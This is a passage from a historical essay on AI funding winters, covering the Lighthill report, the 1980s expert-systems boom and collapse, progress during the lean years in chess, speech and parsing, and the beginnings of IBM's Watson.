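The council printed several responses with Lighthill's survey. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, proposed that B should stand for basic research, which aimed to find the general principles of intelligent behaviour, whether or not a brain used them. He argued that this research had already produced most of the concepts and programming languages on which the other two categories relied. He also replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years. In his view, learning how to write good heuristics was part of the science, even if people supplied them, and nobody could yet know how much heuristics would achieve.

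McCarthy, at Stanford, made the same complaint in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*: Lighthill's categories left out what McCarthy regarded as the main business of AI, the study of problem solving independently of both applications and brains. He also pointed out that the automatic landing system relied on radio signals and a straight, clear runway. A pilot landing on an unmarked dirt strip has to tell it from a road and watch for cows, and a machine would need AI to do that.

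McCarthy acknowledged that the field had problems. He diagnosed a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which somebody programs a computer to do something new and reports it without explaining how the program works. He also wished that inventors of general schemes for intelligence would state their hopes more cautiously. He had bet £250 that chess programs would play much better by 1978, and he lost.

Other replies were less helpful to AI's cause. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill and called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label" for a mixed bunch of activities. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked at Edinburgh, thought AI was valuable mainly for what it could reveal about human thought, and proposed calling such work "cognitive science". *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) places him firmly on Lighthill's side, though he also had some sympathy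 for Sutherland's version of category B. Even Sutherland thought much British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories. He advised against spending a large sum such as £1 million at once, because Britain had too few first-class people to use it.

Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, protested most strongly. He complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans without asking for their opinions, and had not asked to see the experimental robots when he visited Edinburgh. Michie saw robots as equipment for testing theories, like wind tunnels in aerodynamics, and argued that nobody would describe building wind tunnels as the bridge between aircraft design and the study of birds. Agar finds it ironic that Michie had himself drawn the field much as Lighthill later did. In a mid-1960s report on British computing, Michie showed it as a dumbbell with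 automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a question mark on the bar between them.

### Who wanted the report, and what it cost

Agar argues that the inquiry was less independent than it looked, because the Science Research Council had given Lighthill a "preliminary steer". He also traces Lighthill's criticisms to a lifelong principle that the best research stays close to practical problems. Haigh, who draws on Agar, goes further and writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Bushell describes only a "quite strong steer" and mentions the council's worry about the cost of American computers.

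It is easier to show that the council steered Lighthill than that it intended to close a laboratory, and Edinburgh had troubles of its own. The psychologist Richard Gregory had left in 1970, the remaining groups were quarrelling over administration and computer time, and the university was considering moving Longuet-Higgins's group into a separate department. If the council had already made up its mind, the report is weaker evidence about whether AI had failed than people usually assume. Lighthill's arguments could still be right, and the critics had to answer them whatever the council's motives.

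The published survey omitted Lighthill's comments on particular British projects and contained no costed recommendations. The council's own decisions did the damage. Bushell writes that money for basic AI research in Britain "dried up quickly", and the overview that accompanies the online text describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade, until a meeting in 1982 led to a new national programme. Neither source gives an amount. Lighthill told the council's chairman in 1982 that his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, but he was not a neutral judge. The same year, Needham and a colleague recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that it had been short of both.

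The British cut, whatever its size, was small on a world scale. Michie estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times the British one. By that estimate, ending all AI research in Britain would have reduced the two countries' combined effort by less than 5%. Japan had recently announced a £40 million programme to automate factory assembly, which Lighthill himself cited with approval. A worldwide collapse in funding would have required steep cuts in the United States.

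### The field that kept growing

Haigh's evidence against a winter is mainly the growth in membership of SIGART, the special interest group on AI within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computing. SIGART circulated news and summaries of research. It had 1,241 members in 1973, when Lighthill's report came out, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978 it had about 3,500, having grown roughly 23% a year, somewhat faster than before the report. The growth of computing doesn't explain this, because the ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

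Haigh also tracks how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in English-language books. Its frequency stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, then grew steadily from 1970 to 1980. Almost a thousand people registered for the international AI conference in 1977. Haigh concludes that a slowdown at DARPA would have hurt a few famous laboratories most, and that researchers from those laboratories later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so the story left out everyone else's experience.

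SIGART's membership and the count of phrases in books are good evidence of interest in AI but poor evidence of funding. Joining SIGART took a small subscription, whereas an AI laboratory needed a large computer and years of salaries. A student could join because a university had started teaching AI, even while the laboratories that trained the teacher were losing contracts. If ARPA really paid for more AI than the rest of the world and gave most of the money to two universities, cuts at those two could have reduced the world's total funding while SIGART's membership tripled. An American society's membership is also weak evidence about Britain, where the case for a winter is strongest. The phrase count has a further weakness because it includes books by critics such as Dreyfus.

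Yearly budgets for ARPA's AI work would settle much of this dispute, but Haigh gives none. The case for a winter rests on recollections like Moravec's and on single cancellations such as that of the speech programme. Haigh does give some evidence against a winter, noting that Carnegie Mellon, which had started well behind MIT and Stanford, was receiving substantial ARPA money by the 1970s.

In his 2010 history of the field, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, Nils Nilsson calls 1975 to 1985 boom times. His view carries some weight because he worked at the Stanford Research Institute, one of the elite laboratories that a winter should have hurt, and in 1973 he and ten other American researchers had written to Flowers about Lighthill's report. But his decade includes the early expert systems, when companies were investing heavily, so it could have been a boom overall even if a few years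 before 1980 were lean.

### One winter or two

If a winter requires both funding and interest to fall across AI, Haigh is right that the 1970s did not have one. Interest rose throughout the decade, so this would hold even if ARPA had halved its AI budget. Haigh accepts that the later winter was real, so by this definition AI has had one winter.

Counting two AI winters is defensible only if one defines a winter by government money alone and believes that the American cuts were deep, and the depth of those cuts is unproven. The better-documented losses were narrower. American machine translation lost funding after 1966, and basic AI research in Britain lost it after 1973. In both cases, as with ARPA's speech programme, government funders abandoned a line of research, but none of these decisions stopped AI research as a whole. Removing the 1970s leaves one winter instead of two, which makes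 a large difference to any odds estimated from past winters.

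## Why did the expert-systems boom of the 1980s collapse?

Haigh and the historians he disputes agree on only one AI winter, the one that followed the expert-systems boom. During the 1970s, AI researchers had concluded that a program needs a great deal of knowledge about its subject, and that general methods of reasoning can't make up for a lack of it. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford turned this idea into a commercial promise. Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM that Feigenbaum insisted a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough for a program to match the decisions of a highly skilled professional.

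### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

Besides its if-then rules, an expert system has an inference engine, the program that applies them to a particular case. Suppose a computer maker wants a program to complete customers' orders, as XCON did for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). A knowledge engineer, as people in the trade called someone who built these systems, interviews a technician who has prepared orders for years. The technician explains that a disk drive needs a controller, a circuit board that links the drive to the computer, and that every board takes up a slot in the cabinet. The engineer turns the interviews into four rules, which are much simpler than XCON's:

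1. If the order has a disk drive but no controller, add a controller.
2. If the order has a drive and a controller but no cable between them, add a cable.
3. If the order has more boards than slots, add a second cabinet.
4. If the order has two cabinets but only one power supply, add a power supply.

A customer orders a computer with four boards, a cabinet with four slots, and a disk drive. Rule 1 adds a controller, which makes five boards, and rule 2 adds a cable. Five boards don't fit into four slots, so rule 3 adds a second cabinet, and rule 4 adds a power supply for it. No rule mentions both disk drives and power supplies, but the inference engine connects them by treating each rule's conclusion as a new fact.

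This is forward chaining, which starts from the facts and derives whatever follows from them. Backward chaining starts from a question, such as whether the order needs a second power supply. Rule 4 can answer that only if there is a second cabinet, so the engine looks for a rule about cabinets, and continues this way until it reaches facts that are in the order or that the user can provide. Backward chaining suits medical diagnosis because the program asks only for the symptoms and test results relevant to the illness it is checking for.

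The engine contains nothing about computers, so an engineer could keep it and replace the four rules with rules about insurance claims. Feigenbaum's group took the medical rules out of MYCIN, its program for diagnosing blood infections, and called the rest EMYCIN. Software firms sold similar engines as expert-system shells and left the buyers to supply the rules.

### An order outside the rules

Suppose the company brings out a disk drive with a built-in controller, and a customer orders it with the same four boards. Rule 1 finds a drive and no separate controller, so it adds one. The other rules follow as before, and the customer pays for a second cabinet and a second power supply to house a board that does nothing. All four rules worked as the engineer wrote them. A technician would probably spot the mistake because technicians know what a controller is for, while the program has only the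 word "controller" and some rules that contain it.

Engineers called this weakness brittleness, meaning that a system's results became unreliable at or beyond the edge of its knowledge. Senator lists it with other limits that customers gradually discovered. Expert systems had no common sense, could not learn, and coped badly with missing or uncertain information.

A technician could not warn an engineer about a drive that did not yet exist, and specialists also left out things that seemed too obvious to mention. If a technician forgot to say that a controller takes up a slot, the engineer's rules would overfill the cabinet until a test exposed the gap. Researchers came to see the difficulty of collecting and encoding specialists' knowledge, the "knowledge-engineering bottleneck," as the main obstacle to useful AI, and Senator writes that this work was the major cost of an expert system.

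Correcting the rules also took a lot of work. If the engineer changes rule 1 so that it ignores the new drive, the order no longer contains a controller, so rule 2 no longer adds a cable, and the drive arrives without the one it needs to connect to the computer. The engineer has to change rule 2 as well. That is easy with four rules, but XCON's first 480 rules make 114,960 pairs. In most pairs the rules don't affect each other, but somebody has to know which ones do.

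Douglas Lenat tried to fix brittleness by writing down common sense. His project, Cyc, began in 1983 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a consortium formed by American industry, with government support, to meet competition from Japan. Lenat estimated that it would take about 2,000 person-years to encode an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge, after which Cyc would learn the rest by reading. Cyc now has 30 million rules, but Haigh writes that Lenat's vision was never realized, partly because nobody could build a single consistent store of knowledge.

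### What buyers and governments expected

XCON was the industry's favourite proof that expert systems saved money. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, and almost every textbook and magazine article on the subject described how XCON cut months from delivery times. DEC also sold computers to companies building expert systems, so it had a reason to advertise its success.

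Other systems were much less valuable. In a textbook passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report that the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and estimate its savings at $10 million a year. That is about $100,000 for each system in use.

The forecasts for the industry assumed many more successes like XCON. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, an MIT thesis on 1980s AI companies, found 1986 predictions that the AI market would be worth between $2 billion (Financial World magazine) and $12 billion (the consultancy Arthur D. Little) in 1990. Revenue that year was about $400 million, so the forecasts were 5 to 30 times too high. Phillips warns that reputable publications gave very different figures for the same year. Russell and Norvig put the industry at "billions of dollars" in 1988, but they also count robots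 and vision systems.

Governments joined the boom because of Japan. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, including some that people could talk to in ordinary language. Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck presented the project as a grave economic threat in a 1983 book, and Feigenbaum called for an American programme on the scale of the space shuttle. He had also co-founded Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two firms that sold expert systems.

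The American government responded with DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative. Its planners assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale military use as soon as computers got faster. In 1983 Britain began the Alvey programme, which used government and industry money to fund work on expert systems, chips, software engineering and speech. Alvey also restored much of the support that British AI had lost after the Lighthill report.

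Researchers were as keen as the politicians. Kehler, Rosenschein and colleagues (1986) reported that the year's AAAI conference received 817 submissions, about twice as many as in 1984. According to Huxiu, 5,334 people attended.

### Cheaper computers replace Lisp machines

Lisp tags every piece of data as, say, a number or a list. This makes it easy to write programs that manipulate other programs, but ordinary computers of the 1970s handled the tags slowly and had too little memory for large Lisp programs. By 1974 Tom Knight and Richard Greenblatt, of MIT's AI Laboratory, had a prototype of a computer designed for Lisp. It developed into a machine with windows, a mouse and excellent programming tools, years before most offices had anything similar.

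Two companies grew out of the laboratory in 1980. Greenblatt's Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) sold about a dozen computers in its first year, for $100,000 each. Its rival Symbolics raised money faster and soon overtook it. By 1986 customers were spending $200 million a year on Lisp machines. Symbolics had 58% of that market, LMI 13%, Texas Instruments 12% and Xerox 9%. LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987, after investors had put in about $40 million.

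Specialized Lisp machines lost their advantage because general-purpose computers were improving faster. Suppose a special chip runs Lisp four times as fast as an ordinary one. If ordinary chips double in speed every eighteen months, as in the popular version of Moore's law, and the special chip doesn't improve, its lead disappears in three years. Its maker can improve it too, but has far fewer customers to pay for the work. Phillips considers the Symbolics machine much better than a Sun Microsystems workstation, but it cost about twice as much, and the Sun could also run Lisp.

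By 1987, she writes, everybody who wanted a Lisp machine had one. Symbolics had just signed ten-year leases on offices in Massachusetts and Los Angeles, expecting to grow. It cut its staff, went through several chief executives, and sold Lisp boards for other makers' computers, but it filed for bankruptcy in January 1993. Huxiu reports that a finance company bought its assets in 1995 for about $535,000 and that the shareholders got nothing.

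Cheap workstations explain why the hardware firms failed, but not why software sales were disappointing. They should have helped the software firms, whose customers no longer had to buy a $100,000 computer first.

### The government programmes disappoint

Strategic Computing disappointed its backers in most areas, though speech recognition went well. DARPA's leaders quietly dropped the programme's goals and moved the money to high-performance computing, which meant fast arithmetic instead of logical reasoning. Haigh also blames Reagan-era budget cuts for this retreat.

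The cuts hurt because AI firms depended on DARPA for both research money and orders. Phillips argues that founders from universities knew how to win government contracts but found it hard to switch to corporate customers. The trade newsletter market review *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (Cutter Information Corp., 1990) estimated that defence and other government agencies still accounted for 24% of expert-system use.

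The timing suggests that the cuts deepened a bust that had already begun. LMI went bankrupt eight months before DARPA gave up its self-driving vehicle. The Fifth Generation's disappointments came even later, since the project was scheduled to run until about 1992. Phillips lists several explanations for the project's failure, including inflated expectations and unenthusiastic researchers. She also cites J. Marshall Unger, who suggested in 1987 that Japan had backed the project mainly because Western computers handled Japanese writing badly.

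In Britain, the government funded research more successfully than companies used it. Phillips writes that the British business climate made it harder to start firms, so technologies from the Alvey programme less often reached the market through start-ups. *The use of expert systems in business transformation* surveyed British organisations and found that they made very little use of expert systems, often only for routine work.

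### Customers who had to do the hard part

Expert-system shells came with an inference engine but no rules. The rules were the expensive part, so buyers wanted finished systems for their own trade, and Senator concludes that shells were never a viable business. The makers had thought that a customer's computer department could install the software after a little training, but Phillips, who interviewed more than twenty people from the industry, reports that the products were so complicated that most customers needed consultants.

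Consulting made the software firms less profitable, because they had to hire more consultants to sell more of it, whereas they could sell another copy of a finished program at almost no cost. Venture capitalists had invested in them as software businesses and pressed them to produce more products, while the customers needed more help.

Many shells were also written in Lisp, which hardly any corporate programmers knew, and Lisp programmers were scarce and expensive. Expert systems needed data, such as orders or insurance policies, from databases and programs written in other languages, so somebody had to build a connection to each one. Phillips concludes that companies deployed very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s.

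Companies that used expert systems had to keep paying to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems and their rules. Even if each cost $100,000 a year, a generous guess, the bill would have been about $6 million, well below the $40 million DEC claimed to save. But at DuPont, paying one such specialist for each system would have used up the average saving. DuPont's systems may have been simple enough to need much less attention, but the comparison shows why the economics of DEC's XCON did not carry over to a typical company.

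Some systems worked but saved little. Senator gives the example of medical diagnosis, which takes up only a small part of a doctor's day, so even a perfect diagnostic program would hardly increase the number of patients a doctor could see.

### How many systems stayed in use

The best evidence on what happened to the early systems comes from *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995). Gill started from a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications and traced an important subset of them by telephone. Between 1987 and 1992, most had fallen into disuse or their owners had abandoned them. About a third were still thriving.

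Gill concluded that most of the short-lived systems had not failed technically or economically. Users had not accepted them, the developers had left, or the company had changed its priorities or had not managed the change from building the system to maintaining it. These reasons are still partly technical, because a set of rules that needs constant correction is especially vulnerable when the person who wrote it leaves. Brittleness could therefore lead a company to abandon a system that had met all its original targets. It is also hard to say whether a third is a low survival rate without knowing how much ordinary business software of the same age was still in use.

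Meanwhile other companies were still buying. Cutter Information Corp. estimated American sales of the more expensive tools for building expert systems as follows:

| Type of tool | Sales in 1988 | Forecast for 1989 | Sales in 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For PCs and workstations | 3,500 units, $23.5 million | 7,000 units | 4,500 units, about $30 million |
| For mainframes | 175 units, $11 million | 400 units, $25 million | 237 units, about $22 million |

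Sales missed the forecasts, yet revenue from the two types together grew by about half in a year that histories place in the AI winter. Cutter Information Corp. reported that users were growing more confident while vendors went out of business or changed strategy. It counted several hundred large systems and several thousand smaller ones in use, but admitted that its methods were "less than scientific" and that its past figures had usually been a little high. Its optimism about 1991 and 1992 is also hard to reconcile with Gill's results, though he followed old systems and Cutter counted new sales.

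*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published accounts of 440 systems in use, some of which cut the time for tasks from days to minutes. These accounts are good evidence that expert systems could work, but not of how often they did, because companies rarely publish articles about their failures.

Interest fell much further than use. Attendance at the AAAI conference dropped 74%, from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993, according to Huxiu. Part of that drop came from the departure of a trade show. In *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, Buchanan (2005), the association's secretary-treasurer from 1986, recalls that the expert-systems boom had swelled both the conference and its exhibition, so the number of researchers probably fell by less. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) found that the share of news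 articles discussing AI fell from 1987 to its lowest level in 1995. Haigh notes that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the decline may have been mainly American and British.

### What survived as ordinary software

Expert systems had never been sharply different from other programs. In *Expert Systems* (1986), Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik asked whether a payroll program counts as one, since it embodies knowledge of accounting and taxes. The usual answer was that an expert system keeps its rules separate, where people can read and change them, but Bobrow and his colleagues thought this boundary was imprecise too.

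The technique could therefore easily continue under other names. Oracle and other database companies added rule processing to their products. Software Memories' *AI memories*, an industry analyst's recollections, notes that what vendors sold as an expert-system shell would now be called a "rules engine". Inference Corporation's shell influenced CLIPS, which NASA developed in the mid-1980s. Several people told Phillips that once a program succeeded, nobody called it artificial intelligence any more, and she took her title from that remark.

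A few firms did well by selling finished products for one kind of customer. When LMI was failing, the team behind its software for controlling industrial processes left and founded Gensym, which went public in 1996. By 1999 it had more than 250 employees and annual revenue of $35 million. Phillips also mentions i2 and Trilogy, which built knowledge of a particular market into their software so customers had less to add.

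Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that many people doubted, and both were sold by start-ups close to universities. Relational databases became standard in large companies and made Oracle one of the world's most successful businesses, probably because companies already had records of their customers, stock and wages and only needed a better place to store them. Before an expert system could do anything, its buyer had to find out what the specialists knew and record it.

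### How close the language-model boom is

In his comparison of the two booms, published in the proceedings of the 2026 AAAI conference, Senator expected language models to become one more tool for software developers, though he could not rule out that they would transform the world. He drew three lessons from the 1980s: researchers should claim less, a new AI technique is usually most useful as part of a larger system, and projects should start from a business problem rather than the technology. He deliberately left out the arguments over whether language models can reason or will stop making things up. This keeps the comparison fair to both sides but omits most of what would decide whether the current boom ends the same way.

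The hardware comparison is the weakest, because the biggest companies now buy specialised chips in bulk. A cheaper chip could still hurt a particular chipmaker, as Sun hurt Symbolics, but it would make language models cheaper to run.

Language models also remove much of the bottleneck, because the text they learn from includes explanations of what controllers do. Given the order that the four rules failed on, a good model would probably answer correctly that the drive needs no separate controller. It might also make up a part that the company doesn't sell. Senator points out that the knowledge in these models is hard to examine, because it is spread over huge numbers of weights. In an expert system, an engineer can at least find and change a faulty rule.

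DEC had to pay its own staff to keep XCON up to date, whereas the supplier of a language model maintains it and can improve it for all its customers at once. This is a strong reason to doubt that companies will abandon language models for the reasons Gill found.

The closest parallel with today is the difficulty of fitting the technology into a business. Senator cites a Stanford report that 78% of organisations used AI for at least one function, and an MIT project's finding that 95% of companies' trials of generative AI were failing. That failure rate is what one would expect if companies had again bought a general tool and found that most of the work was connecting it to their own records and habits. It doesn't show that the technology is useless, because trials cost little and most new projects fail.

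## Did AI stop improving when the money left?

Haigh describes the slump after the expert-systems boom as lasting two decades. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, he writes that attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. He also notes that the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, went to work outside AI every year from 1995 to 2010.

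Attendance and prizes measure interest, though, and AI programs could have kept improving while fewer people paid attention. Finding out whether they did requires a test that people ran before, during and after the bust, and chess has the longest such record.

### Chess ratings up to Deep Blue

A chess player's Elo rating rises when the player does better than expected and falls when the player does worse. Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% in their games. Masters start at about 2200 and grandmasters at 2500, and Garry Kasparov was the first person to pass 2800.

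In the table, the 1966 rating comes from *Computers and Chess*, a history on Chess.com. The 1980 estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The others come from Regan.

| Date | Program | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Mac Hack VI, after its first tournament | 1243 |
| About 1980 | The best programs | About 2000 |
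| Early 1980s | Cray Blitz and Belle | Above 2200 |
| 1988 | HiTech | Above 2400 |
| About 1988 | Deep Thought | 2552 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | About 2850 |

By these figures, the best program gained about 54 points a year from 1966 to 1980 and about 50 a year from 1980 to 1997. But Deep Blue's 1997 rating is uncertain. Six games are too few for an ordinary rating, so Regan estimated it from the quality of Deep Blue's moves, which he measured with a later program. His margin of error is 190 points either way, so the gain between Deep Thought and Deep Blue, the years when AI was least popular, could have been anywhere from 12 to 54 points a year.

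The Swedish Chess Computer Association's list is better evidence, because it is based on thousands of games between programs on standard hardware. Grace finds that ratings on the list rose smoothly by about 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds only one notable jump between 1984 and 2018. It came in 2008, equaled about four years of normal progress, and was partly due to new hardware. Both studies used Wikipedia's copy of the list, so they don't confirm each other, but neither shows a slowdown in the 1990s.

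Deep Blue is weak evidence about research without money, since IBM built it. It lost to Kasparov in 1996, then won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½ after a heavy upgrade. It had 480 specialised processors and examined 200 million positions a second, while the programs on the Swedish list needed no such machine. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found that the cost of chess computers peaked in the two years when Deep Blue played Kasparov.

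Experts in 1990 disagreed about whether a computer would become world chess champion. Hans Berliner, who built HiTech, and his colleagues concluded that searching deeper without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. The Deep Thought team projected a rating of 3400. Seven years later, Deep Blue's strength fell between the two forecasts.

### Language, logic and Go

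Grace collected several other series that cover some or all of the lean years:

| Task | Progress |
|---|---|
| Playing Go | About one handicap stone a year for three decades |
| Parsing, or working out a sentence's grammar | 60–77% correct in 1989, 90% in 1992, 93.2% in 2008 |
| Mixed integer programming, used to plan production | Some programs roughly doubled in speed every year, on the same hardware |
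| Solving a logic puzzle | 1,805 seconds in 1994, 0.01 seconds in 2001 |
| Extracting facts from news stories | About 40% correct in 1979, about 65% around 2012 |

(A handicap stone is an extra piece that the weaker Go player gets at the start.)

These series are less reliable than the chess ratings. Researchers measured parsing on different texts in different years. The logic puzzle comes from a set that João Marques-Silva chose to illustrate fast progress, and the hardware used is unknown. No program he listed up to 2008 solved another puzzle in the set. The last row comes from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who warned that the two scores were not comparable. Grace adds that easily measured skills may improve faster than others, because researchers aim to improve the measure.

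Parsing error rates fell from at least 23% to 10% in three years at the start of the AI winter, then took another sixteen years to reach about 7%. According to Haigh, statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in parsing by about 1992. If the figures are roughly right, the change of method mattered more than AI's funding.

Speech recognition improved too. In 1984, eight years after Harpy met its thousand-word target, IBM had a system that could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of five thousand words, although a mainframe needed all night to process one sentence. By the end of the 1990s, people could buy Dragon Naturally Speaking and dictate to a home computer.

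Ordinary conversation was much harder to transcribe. Grace cites the speech researcher Roger Moore, who claimed in 2012 that error rates for conversation were levelling off at between 20% and 50%. She also cites two studies of transcribing broadcast news, in which each tenfold increase in training recordings removed about the same number of errors. In 2003, Moore had extended that trend and estimated that perfect transcription would require between 600,000 and 10 million hours of training recordings, or roughly 70 to 1,100 years of audio.

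### Useful work under other names

Several methods behind later booms come from these years. Judea Pearl, at the University of California, Los Angeles, spent the 1980s developing Bayesian networks, which represent how strongly one should believe each of several connected statements. Suppose a neglected car has a 10% chance of a flat battery and, independently, a 10% chance of an empty tank, and either will stop it from starting. Over 100 mornings, on average, the battery is flat on ten and the tank is empty on ten, with both on one of those mornings, so the car fails to start on 19. When it fails, the chance of a flat battery is therefore 10 in 19, or 53%. If the driver then sees that the tank is empty, the chance of a flat battery drops back to 10%.

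An expert system with the rule "if the car won't start, suspect the battery" has no natural way to drop that conclusion when the driver finds the fuel tank empty. Some expert systems did attach degrees of confidence to their conclusions, but Haigh writes that they calculated these degrees from arbitrary rules. Pearl published his method in a 1988 book and won the Turing Award in 2011, the first for AI after a long gap.

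IBM began taking a statistical approach to speech recognition in the 1970s because it wanted a new use for its mainframes as smaller computers took customers away. Frederick Jelinek's group there used hidden Markov models, which guess each word partly from how often it follows the one before, instead of trying to teach the computer grammar. If a sound could be "to", "two" or "too" and the previous word was "want", the program would choose "to", because "want to" is common in written English. Such a model needs a great deal of text, and IBM found much of it in 100 million words of legal documents it had transcribed while defending itself in antitrust cases. In the late 1980s the company applied similar statistics to machine translation, a field that American sponsors had abandoned two decades earlier.

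Backpropagation made neural networks useful for reading handwriting. Researchers at Bell Labs, including Yann LeCun, trained networks on digits supplied by the US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read ZIP codes. LeCun's convolutional networks suited the job because they had much less to learn. A unit connected to every pixel of a 20-by-20 image needs 400 weights, while a convolutional network can apply a five-by-five-pixel detector, with only 25 weights, at every position. It can therefore recognise a pen stroke wherever it appears in the image. In 1996 the manufacturer NCR built Bell Labs' technology into machines that read cheques.

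Companies paid for much of this work, for reasons that had little to do with AI's reputation. Universities supported some of it too. Geoffrey Hinton moved from Carnegie Mellon to Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on missile defence, and made Canada a centre for neural networks.

Many of these researchers did not call their work AI. ARPA had counted speech recognition as AI in the 1970s, but IBM did not, and neural-network researchers usually preferred "machine learning" or "pattern recognition". According to Haigh, the bust had stigmatised the name, and the main AI societies still favoured programs based on hand-written rules, so neural-network specialists felt more at home elsewhere. Their own conference, now called NeurIPS, began in 1987 and was much larger than the AAAI meeting by the 2010s. When the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge invited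 machine-learning specialists to help run the main European AI conference in 2011, few were interested. So part of the decline of "AI" was a change of label, as Drew McDermott had predicted in 1984.

### Did neural networks arrive late?

The busts may have done harm despite the steady gains in chess and speech, because research that lost its support may have left no results to measure. Neural networks are the most likely example. Most computer science departments dropped them after Minsky and Papert's book in 1969, and backpropagation became widely known only seventeen years later. Interest rose again in the mid-1990s, but neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s.

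In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students spent a summer applying neural networks to speech at Microsoft. Within months they matched a system Microsoft had developed for more than a decade, which suggests companies had neglected a promising method. Grants for AI also became harder to get after the 1980s, so there were fewer places for graduate students and postdocs. Senator argues that busts change which research gets done as well as how much companies invest.

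There are two reasons to doubt that a shortage of AI money caused a long delay. First, neural networks lost out to rule-based programs while AI as a whole was growing. Second, the bust of the late 1980s weakened rule-based programs, and Haigh thinks it made room for new ideas, so it may even have helped neural networks.

The other is that the method needed more computing power than people had. Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power used by chess programs grew by an average of 38% a year. If the computers available for neural networks had improved at the same rate, a network that took a week to train in 2009 would have taken about twelve years in 1989. More money could have bought bigger machines and paid people to find better training methods on small problems, but it could hardly have made up that difference.

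Nobody can measure any delay directly, because that would require knowing how far neural networks would have come with better funding. Comparing countries doesn't solve the problem either. AI funding rose in South Korea in the early 1990s, for instance, but its researchers could read the same papers as everyone else. AI clearly lost money and prestige after 1987. The record contains no good evidence that programs improved more slowly as a result, though that remains possible.

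### Computers that AI budgets didn't pay for

Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers' computers do. Offices and households bought most of those computers, so prices kept falling regardless of AI grants. Graphics processors didn't depend on AI grants either, because manufacturers developed them largely for video games. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever used them to train AlexNet, a convolutional network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the deep-learning boom.

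Even in chess, it is hard to say how much of the progress came from hardware. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. At 38% growth a year, a tenfold increase takes about seven years, which would account for 34 of the 37.6 points that programs gained per year between 1957 and 2019. They conclude that computing power explains 88% of the variation in performance. Grace attributes only about half of the progress to hardware. A LessWrong post, *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, estimates hardware's share at 30–50% for 2013 to 2021. It reports that the 2013 version of the program Stockfish needed about 32 times as much computing power to match the 2021 version, while ordinary computers had become only eight times faster.

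The 88% probably overstates what hardware contributed by itself. Software and hardware improved together, so comparing ratings with computing power alone attributes some of the programmers' gains to hardware. Better software also increases the benefit of faster hardware. A chess player typically has 30 to 40 legal moves, but Regan explains that a program can safely ignore enough lines of play to effectively consider only about six moves at each step. Later heuristics reduced that to fewer than two. A computer ten times faster can look only one step further ahead with six choices per step, but at least three steps further with two.

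Thompson and colleagues cite a test suggesting that a modern chess program would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1994 PC, three years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more computing power. Better ideas could in principle have produced the result sooner. But programmers tuned modern programs through huge numbers of test games on fast computers, so people in 1994 probably could not have written one, even with generous funding.

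In March 1998, the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the most powerful one that any researcher could use (Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, 1998). If it was the typical computer, he suggested, funders could speed up AI by giving a few researchers supercomputers and firing the rest. Chess supports both possibilities, since programs on the Swedish list improved along with ordinary computers, while IBM reached the world champion's level sooner by building a much larger machine. Today's language models depend far more on spending like IBM's.

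## Why did IBM Watson Health and the first driverless-car companies fall short?

After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, IBM looked for another contest that would attract as much interest and be closer to its business. It chose Jeopardy!, an American television quiz with clues on almost any subject. According to *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), IBM's commercial aim was a program that could answer questions directly and give its reasons, to help people make decisions in fields such as health care. Companies kept much of their knowledge in written documents, and keyword search only gave their staff a list of documents to read.

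### How Watson answered a quiz clue

A Jeopardy! contestant who buzzes in and answers wrongly loses money, so a program needs a good estimate of its chance of being right. To compete with champions, it would have to attempt about 70% of the clues, get more than 80% of those right, and answer each in about three seconds. IBM's researchers spent many months adapting an older system and other people's published methods with little success, then redesigned almost everything.

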